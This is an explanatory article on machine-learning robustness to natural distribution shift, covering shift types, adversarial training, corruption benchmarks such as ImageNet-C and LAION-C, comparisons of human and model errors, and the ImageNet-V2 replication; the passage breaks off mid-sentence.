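# Robustness to natural distribution shift and its relation to adversarial robustness

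## What is distribution shift, and how does it differ from an adversarial attack?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it meets in use. It can happen without anyone trying to fool the model. For example, accuracy can fall when software trained to spot tumours on slides from a few hospitals is used at another hospital, or when an animal classifier is used with new camera traps. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, and standard models did substantially worse on the new data in all ten. It also examined shifts that caused no appreciable drop, so the loss is common but not inevitable. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have mostly treated the two as separate problems, according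 to *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the work that connects them, but the same mathematics describes both.

### Why a good test score guarantees so little

Take a classifier: a model that receives an input x, say a photograph, and returns a label y, say "cat" or "dog". The examples it learns from come from a training distribution P(x,y), which gives the probability of every pairing of input and label. The model has parameters θ, in a neural network often millions of numbers, and a loss L(θ; x, y) measures how wrong its output is on one example. Ideally, training would find the θ with the lowest average loss over the whole of P. Nobody has the whole of P, only n examples from it, so developers minimise the average over those:

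(1/n) · [L(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is ordinary training.

Developers hold back some examples as a test set to measure how well the trained model works. If the test examples come from P and were not used in training, the model's accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on P. With 10,000 test images and a score of 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Data drawn from P are called in-distribution (ID). When the model is in use, its data come from some distribution Q(x,y), and if Q differs from P, they are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The standard error does not apply to accuracy on Q, because none of the test examples were drawn from Q.

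Without some assumption about how the test distribution Q relates to the training distribution P, no method can guarantee its accuracy on Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. Then Q(x) = P(x) while Q(y∣x) = 1 − P(y∣x), so a classifier that scored 97% on P scores 3% on Q, and the pictures contain no sign of the change.

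Theorists therefore bound the error on Q by the error on P plus a measure of how far apart the two are, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also uses this form. The simplest version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. One such event is the model making an error, so error on Q ≤ error on P + distance. This bound is usually too loose to be useful. If P consists of photographs and Q of cartoons, almost any program can tell them apart, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on language models under shift, reports that distances of this kind generally give vacuous bounds.

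In practice, distribution shift can come from how the data were collected. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would score just as well on a test set collected the same way. That score would not show whether the classifier could detect the disease in a 70-year-old at a clinic. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that accuracy on the development test set often fails to carry over to new clinical data.

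### Four kinds of shift

P(x,y) can be split either as P(x)·P(y∣x), the inputs and then the label for each input, or as P(y)·P(x∣y), the labels and then the inputs for each label. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y∣x) | A cat-and-dog classifier learns from photographs, then meets cartoons |
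| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x∣y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x), the right label for a given input | often P(x) | The usual name for a soft drink differs from one American region to the next |
| Subpopulation shift | the proportions of the groups in the data | the distribution within each group | A system trained mostly on American English gets mostly British users |

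The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that are more common in use count for more. This fails when Q contains inputs that P never produces, such as cartoons for a classifier trained only on photographs, because the weight is infinite and there are no training examples to apply it to. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when x causes y, and label shift when y causes x, as an illness causes its symptoms.

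Concept shift is the hardest of the four. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Concept shift can also arise because x omits relevant information. For example, "queer" is an insult from some speakers and a reclaimed name from others, so for a program that rates the toxicity of comments without information about the speaker, P(y∣x) changes with the community it serves.

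In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose weights change from α₁, α₂ and so on in training to β₁, β₂ and so on in use. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from domain generalisation, where the groups met in use had zero weight in training, as when slides come from a hospital that contributed none to the training data.

Real distribution shifts are seldom purely covariate, label or concept shift. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took a model trained at Duke University and tested it on mammograms from Emory University and the software vendor iCAD. The model classifies the edge of a mass, which radiologists use as a clue to cancer. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at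 iCAD. The sites differed in several ways. One manufacturer's machines produced 63 of Duke's 78 test images, while another's produced all of Emory's (covariate shift). Spiked edges, the most worrying type, appeared in 17 of 103 images at Emory and on 280 of 449 masses at iCAD (label shift). A single radiologist labelled Duke's training images, while Emory's labels came from routine examination records, which may well add some concept shift. The samples are small, and the study can't show how much of the drop each difference caused.

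Even a change in how common a disease is can combine more than one kind of shift. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* observes that the underlying difference between hospitals is in how common the disease's causes are. If pneumonia becomes more common because a new virus is circulating, the X-rays of pneumonia patients will probably look different too, so both P(y) and P(x∣y) change.

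### Two worked examples

Label shift can make a test's positive results less reliable even when the test itself has not changed. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of ill people) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of healthy people). In a group of 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 ill people and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy people. Its positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person is ill, is 450/500, or 90%. If only a tenth of the 1,000 people are ill, the test flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its positive predictive value falls to 90/180, or 50%.

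Accuracy is 90% in both populations, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change. Label shift leaves P(x∣y) fixed, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but predictive value depends on P(y∣x), which changes with P(y). *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* therefore advises against computing predictive values from studies that recruit one patient for every healthy volunteer, a design that sets prevalence at 50% regardless of its value in the population. The assumption of a fixed P(x∣y) is only approximate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable, but notes that they can vary indirectly with prevalence.

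In the other example, a model is right on 97% of cases in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 40% of cases in the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40%, about 94%. The same model would score 68.5% on data where the two groups are equal in size, and 40% on data from the small group alone.

That last figure is the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so changing the proportions cannot bring it below the worst-group accuracy. This lower bound holds for every subpopulation shift among those groups, but not for shifts that change the groups themselves.

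### Core and spurious features

When a model does much worse on one group, it is often because the model relies on a property that is correlated with the label in most but not all of the training data. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label in every setting. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

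Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to show the difference. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) calls the bird the "invariant" feature. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images. It is right half the time on a test set where every bird appears equally often on land and water, and always wrong on waterbirds over land. A standard image network, trained in the ordinary way on 4,795 images, only 56 of which showed a waterbird on land, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst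 group.

Ordinary training minimises average loss, and using the background lowers that loss. The objective does not mark the background as the wrong sort of evidence, and in nature a lake behind a bird is a fair clue. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the settings in which the model has to work. People have to specify those settings when they choose Q, because P does not contain that information.

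### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In the standard definition, given by Karunanayake and colleagues, an adversarial example for an input x is x′ = x + δ, where the change δ flips the model's output and has size ‖δ‖ₚ of at most ε, the perturbation budget. The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A common budget for small colour photographs, which Bai, He and colleagues (2025) also use in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. This lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

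The norm is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left makes no meaningful difference to a viewer but can exceed the budget many times over. The idea works even less well for text, because there is no natural measure of a small change to a sentence.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its objective in the form that the field still uses:

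minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over examples (x, y) from P. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unmodified examples, whereas this objective minimises the average loss after an attacker has changed each example to raise its loss as much as the budget allows. The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent. It starts from a point in the ball of allowed inputs around x, moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Training then updates θ on the attacked inputs and runs a new attack on the next batch.

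If the true inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed attack can do much harm there. Projected gradient descent cannot guarantee this, because it finds a strong attack without proving that it is the strongest. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that attacks of the same type will not do much better, but it does not rule out stronger attacks of other types. The defence was also far from complete, since their network for small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

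### Both are errors on another distribution

Under natural shift, we measure the model's average error on examples from Q, whereas under attack we measure a worst case, the fraction of examples x from P for which some input within ε of x fools the model. Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* gives an argument that turns the worst-case measure into an average error like the one used for natural shift.

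If we replace x in every example (x, y) from P with the point in the ball around x where the model's loss is highest, and keep the label y, the resulting examples form a new distribution, P̂. The model's average loss on P̂ equals its average worst-case loss on P. For example, suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker can make it misclassify 49 of those 95. The model's ordinary average accuracy on the 100 attacked images is then 46%.

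The distribution P̂ is also close to P in an exact sense. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most ε when one can pair off their points so that no pair lies more than ε apart, a fact that *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses to connect several definitions of adversarial error. Any Q within that distance of P comes from moving points by at most ε, and no such movement can raise the loss more than moving each point to its worst position. So adversarial error is the highest average error over all distributions within distance ε of P, and adversarial training minimises it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves the same equivalence. (The equality needs some technical conditions, which *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* investigates.)

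Seen this way, several training objectives differ only in the set of distributions they cover. Ordinary training covers P alone, minimising the worst group's error covers every mixture of the known groups, and adversarial training covers a small ball around P. The general scheme, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average loss over a chosen set of distributions. It also allows intermediate cases. For example, Bai and colleagues study an attacker whose budget limits the typical perturbation across the whole dataset instead of the perturbation of each image, so the attacker can leave alone the images that the model already gets wrong and perturb the rest more.

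Natural shifts differ from adversarial attacks in three ways. First, the worst-case distribution P̂ depends on the model's parameters θ, so changing the model changes P̂, whereas the patients at a new hospital are the same whichever model the hospital uses. Second, natural shifts are much larger. Two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart can differ by far more than 8 steps in thousands of pixels, so a guarantee over the ε-ball around the first does not cover the second. Third, an attack is close to being a covariate shift by definition, since it changes the input but not the correct label, while some natural shifts are not covariate shifts.

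Evidence so far does not settle whether robustness to distribution shift carries over to adversarial attacks, or the reverse. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruption but fail on photographs from a different dataset. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues put attacks, new domains and dataset biases under one definition of distribution shift, and report that a method that helps with one of them sometimes helps with another and sometimes makes it worse. It remains unclear whether the two kinds of failure have a common cause, such as reliance on features that a new setting and an attacker can both disturb. If they do, one remedy might improve both; otherwise, making a model more robust inside the ε-ball may reduce its accuracy on the shifts it meets in use.

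## How well do image models cope with corrupted images, compared with people?

Common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog are the easiest natural shift to study, because software can add them in any amount to any labelled photograph and the label stays correct. Until about 2020, people recognised corrupted images far better than neural networks did. The best models now match or beat people on many of these tests, but the images they get wrong differ from those people get wrong, and some corruptions that look mild still greatly reduce their accuracy.

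### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and wrote software for 15 corruptions in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
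- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph yields 75 altered versions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Developers may train on clean images and images altered in other ways, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, because a model's score would then overstate its robustness to corruption in general.

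Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates on one corruption at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

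CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AlexNet's error rates at five increasing levels of fog are 55, 65, 75, 85 and 90%, which add up to 370, and a newer model's are 35, 45, 60, 75 and 81%, which add up to 296. The newer model's corruption error is 296/370, or 80%. It may be below 100% only because the newer model classifies clean images better, even if fog raises its error rate just as much. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. If AlexNet's clean error is 44% and the newer model's is 24%, the sums become 370 − 5 × 44 = 150 and 296 − 5 × 24 = 176, and the relative corruption error is 176/150, or 117%. The newer model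 makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate more than it raises AlexNet's.

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed in those years. Larger networks did better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. Even tiny changes to an image could alter the predictions of networks of that time. On ImageNet-P, a companion test made of short sequences of slightly differing images, ResNet-18 changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the only difference was a small change of scale.

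### From worse than people to better

Hendrycks and Dietterich assumed that people cope well with such images and did not test this. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had measured human performance on a similar set of distortions. They collected 82,880 responses to 12 kinds of distorted image, with five or six people for most kinds, and tested three well-known networks on the images. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. The short exposure and the noise limit how much the brain can process the image repeatedly, which makes the comparison fairer because the networks process it in a single pass.

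People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and on images with altered colours. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image, whereas people still spread their answers across the categories.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but usually not on others. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) scored no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. This complicates later comparisons, because a high score on a distortion may come from general robustness or from training on similar images.

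By 2021 the gap in accuracy between image models and people had largely closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 test sets. Twelve sets used distortions, most applied at several strengths, and the other five included sketches and silhouettes. Standard networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images still trailed people. A vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, exceeded average human accuracy after training on 14 million images. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million, beat people by a wide margin.

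People again had only a fifth of a second per image, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that people might do better with more time. They also noted that it is hard to separate familiar from unfamiliar images for models trained on huge private collections. The 400 million captioned images on which OpenAI trained its CLIP model probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

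Two observers can each be right on 80% of images and still fail on quite different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure, error consistency, that asks whether two observers err on the same images more often than chance would produce. It compares the observed agreement c_obs, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, with the agreement expected from two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

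c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and negative values mean less. If both are right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of images, most of that agreement is expected by chance, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested 16 early networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings and on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, κ between networks and people was close to zero, while the networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with one another. In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues still found a substantial gap in κ on 12 of the 17 test sets. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, texture–shape conflicts and blurred images), people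 were still more accurate, but the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. CLIP did best among the models trained on large datasets.

κ has two weaknesses that matter for reading these results. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed that unequal accuracies put a ceiling on it. If one observer is right on far more images than the other, the two must disagree on at least the difference, however similar their methods are. The 12 test sets with a persistent gap are those where models were more accurate than people, so the ceiling may account for part of the gap there. The measure is also noisy. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval covers about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 data. After recalculating the published results with confidence intervals, Klein and colleagues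 concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between one model and another are not statistically significant.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data, grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, were the most consistently human-like across the difficulty groups, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another.

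### LAION-C: new distortions for web-scale models

ImageNet-C could test how well models trained on ImageNet handle unfamiliar corruptions, because ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs. Web-scale models learn from collections such as LAION-400M, which contains 400 million web images, and blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common there. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found matching pictures. Modern models had accuracies close to 60% or higher on ImageNet-C even at the highest severities, and their scores had become similar. These results could reflect robustness, but they could also reflect familiarity with the corruptions, as with the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a single type of noise in 2018.

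Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, 273 in each of 16 broad categories, for a total of more than 130,000 test images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The last column gives the highest score among the models the paper lists in detail.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
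|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
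| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over the image | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

To check that LAION-C images are further from the training data than ImageNet-C images, Li and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes two sets of images through a network and compares the averages and spreads of the resulting features, so a larger number means less similar sets. The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also noted that the same models do much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because a test can also be hard when the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the images. To address this, they trained one vision transformer further on 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose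 from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so much of the information was still there.

In the human experiment, 19 university students each classified 600 images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Li and colleagues compared the students with 58 specialised vision models, and also tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the images.

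The best model, a vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, against 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, while a ResNet-50, the kind of network that had trailed people a few years earlier, scored 19.9%. But the best person beat the listed models on mosaics and tied with them on glitched images, and people did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

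The 55.2% for the best person averages the top scores on the six distortions and is not one individual's score, because each participant worked on only two distortions. This also means that only about six people attempted each distortion, and a larger group would probably contain someone better. The model figures are also the best of many, and the lead on the checkerboard and the geometric shapes is far too large for this to reverse it.

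### What low error consistency adds

κ between models and people on LAION-C ran from about 0 to 0.4, with a maximum near 0.45 in the paper's appendix. This is about the same range as for the older models, so accuracy had risen without the errors becoming more human-like. Li and colleagues infer that the models reach their high scores by strategies that people do not use.

The ceiling that Klein and colleagues described applies here too. On the checkerboard, EVA-G was right on 97.2% of images and people on 53.1%, so the two must disagree on at least 44.1% of images, and c_obs is at most 0.559. Chance agreement is 0.529, so κ cannot exceed about 0.06 even if the model gets right every image that people get right. Across all six distortions, where the accuracies are 67.5% and 47.0%, the ceiling is about 0.60. The accuracy gap therefore explains low κ on some distortions, but overall κ could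 still have been above 0.45. Li and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for κ, and because every participant saw different images, agreement between two people cannot be calculated from their data.

The sticker and shape distortions give more direct evidence that models use a different strategy from people. At the highest intensity, these distortions cover more than 90% of the object, yet some models still classify the image correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use what remains of the background. If so, they are relying on a shortcut, like identifying a bird by the water behind it, and their advantage would shrink on images where the background no longer predicted the label.

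People who oversee an image classifier tend to expect errors on images they find hard themselves. When κ is low, their own difficulty with an image is a poor guide to whether the model will fail on it. But a person and a model that fail on different images can catch some of each other's mistakes.

### Does visible damage measure difficulty?

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested whether images that look worse are harder for models, as the severity levels in ImageNet-C suggest. It covered 11 openly available vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. It altered the pictures in 49 ways. Of these, 42 came at low, middle and high severity and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which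 tests reasoning in 30 academic subjects. The averages below cover the nine models that answered directly. The two models that reason at length before answering were compared separately.

On MMBench, frosted-glass blur at its lowest severity lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the most severe dimming lowered it by 1.6. Flipping images vertically lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and inverting their colours by 10.1, more than most of the high-severity corruptions did. The largest losses, up to 33.9 points for one model, came from upsampling, which resizes the image by interpolating between pixels, and elastic distortion, which stretches small regions. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity settings lowered accuracy by a point or less.

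Part of this contrast comes from how the levels were chosen. Saxena and colleagues set low, middle and high separately for each corruption, so "high" dimming does not necessarily remove more information than "low" glass blur. Results within a single corruption are better evidence against the assumption. Averaged over the nine models, the loss from glass blur was largest at low severity and smallest at high severity, on both sets of questions. This could come from how the blur program handles its settings as well as from the models. Either way, a system that copes with the most severe version of a corruption may not cope with milder ones.

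Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are fragile because their image encoders cut the picture into patches. Blurring an image as if through frosted glass, or resizing it, moves detail within and between patches, whereas dimming it leaves the detail in place. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing the models with ones whose encoders don't use patches.

Corruption also lowers accuracy more when the question depends more on the image. Removing the images lowered average accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, because the text of many MMMU-Pro questions gives the model enough to guess from. The researchers therefore divided the accuracy lost to each corruption by the accuracy lost without the image. On MMBench, high-severity upsampling removed 65.6% of the benefit of the image. On MMMU-Pro, upsampling and elastic distortion made one small model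 less accurate than it was with no image.

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the arbitrary severity settings with a scale based on how much a distortion lowers human accuracy. This puts noise, blur and contrast on one scale. It also fits human behaviour well, since people's errors were more alike under different distortions of similar difficulty than under weak and strong versions of the same distortion. The scale suits comparisons of how people and models fail, but it would not have predicted the models' difficulties on LAION-C. The average person scored only about ten points higher on the checkerboard than on the vertical lines, while the best model scored 40 points higher. *DistortBench* (2026) shows a similar mismatch when people and vision-language models had to name the distortion in an image. People recognised the over-smoothing left by noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, while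 the models averaged 26.2%. The human figures come from small samples, in some cases only seven images for a distortion.

### Later models

In tests from 2026, corruption still lowered the accuracy of newer models, but the size of the loss varied greatly from one test to another. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 models that accept text, images and sound. Image noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, so the proprietary models had no advantage there. They did have an advantage on milder corruptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro even appeared to gain accuracy on five kinds of image corruption. The paper warns that several of its corruptions have confounds, and it limits any claim of improved accuracy to six corruptions.

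*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) found much less sensitivity to noise in GLM-5.3, a language model fitted with an added image module. On MMMU-Pro, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 made no measurable difference (+0.35 points, 95% interval −1.5 to +2.2). Noise of 0.25 lowered the score by 5.6 points (interval 0.6 to 10.6). The two papers used different noise levels, and other models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the picture, so the results do not show that GLM-5.3 is the more robust model.

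Newer and larger models are not always the most robust. On the science questions in *BRUCE* (2026), which gradually damages images, two older open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, held up best in a comparison that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the results are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions with undamaged images, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with how the questions were formatted or the answers recorded.

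These three comparisons include only models, so they cannot show whether the newest systems still have the lead over people that Li and colleagues found. That lead was measured on a narrow task, choosing one of 16 categories for a single object. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested reading instead, using Chinese characters with their parts cut up and rearranged and English words printed over one another. People read them with little trouble, while the vision-language models of the time failed almost completely.

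## Why do classifiers do worse on new photographs of familiar objects?

Image classifiers also lose accuracy on unaltered photographs. In 2019 a team collected new photographs by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's test images, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. A flaw in how the team matched the two sets for difficulty accounts for about two thirds of that drop. Accuracy drops much further on photographs chosen because they show objects in odd poses, fool a model, or show drawings and sculptures. These larger drops reflect both weaknesses in the models and the way people chose the images.

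### Rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For almost ten years, developers compared models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images and kept the versions that scored best. A model could therefore score well because its developers had, in effect, tuned it to those images, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for this by building new test sets. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found accuracy drops of 4% to 10%.

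Their new CIFAR-10 set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 also came from. They matched CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each category, and two members of the team labelled the images following the original instructions.

To build ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images, researchers searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 pictures and picked all those that showed a given object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate the spread of their selection frequencies in each category and choose ten new images per category with the same spread.

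| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

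Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way. Adaptive overfitting is also an unlikely cause. If it were responsible, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the original images. Instead, the ranking of the models barely changed and the better models lost less. Across models, each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues noted that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

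*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested whether the choice of images explained the drop by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of candidates as the matched set. The matched set had an average selection frequency (the share of annotators who picked an image as an example of its class) of 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. They scored 3.2 points lower on a set averaging 0.85 and 2.1 points higher on one averaging 0.93. All three sets had correct labels, so the choice of which correct photographs to include moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

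### How noisy votes made the new images harder

The matched set's average selection frequency (0.73) was slightly above that of the original images (0.71), so it should have been no harder, yet classifiers did worse on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the small number of votes per image.

With only about ten votes, an image's measured frequency can be well above or below its true frequency, the share that a very large number of workers would give. These errors average out over all images, but they don't average out among images that someone has selected for their measured frequency. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 60% would pick an ambiguous one. ImageNet's images have already passed a quality filter, so say that 80% of them are clear, against 30%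 of the Flickr candidates. Now take an image from each source that got 8 votes out of 10. A clear image gets exactly 8 votes 19% of the time and an ambiguous one 12% of the time. The ImageNet image is then clear with probability

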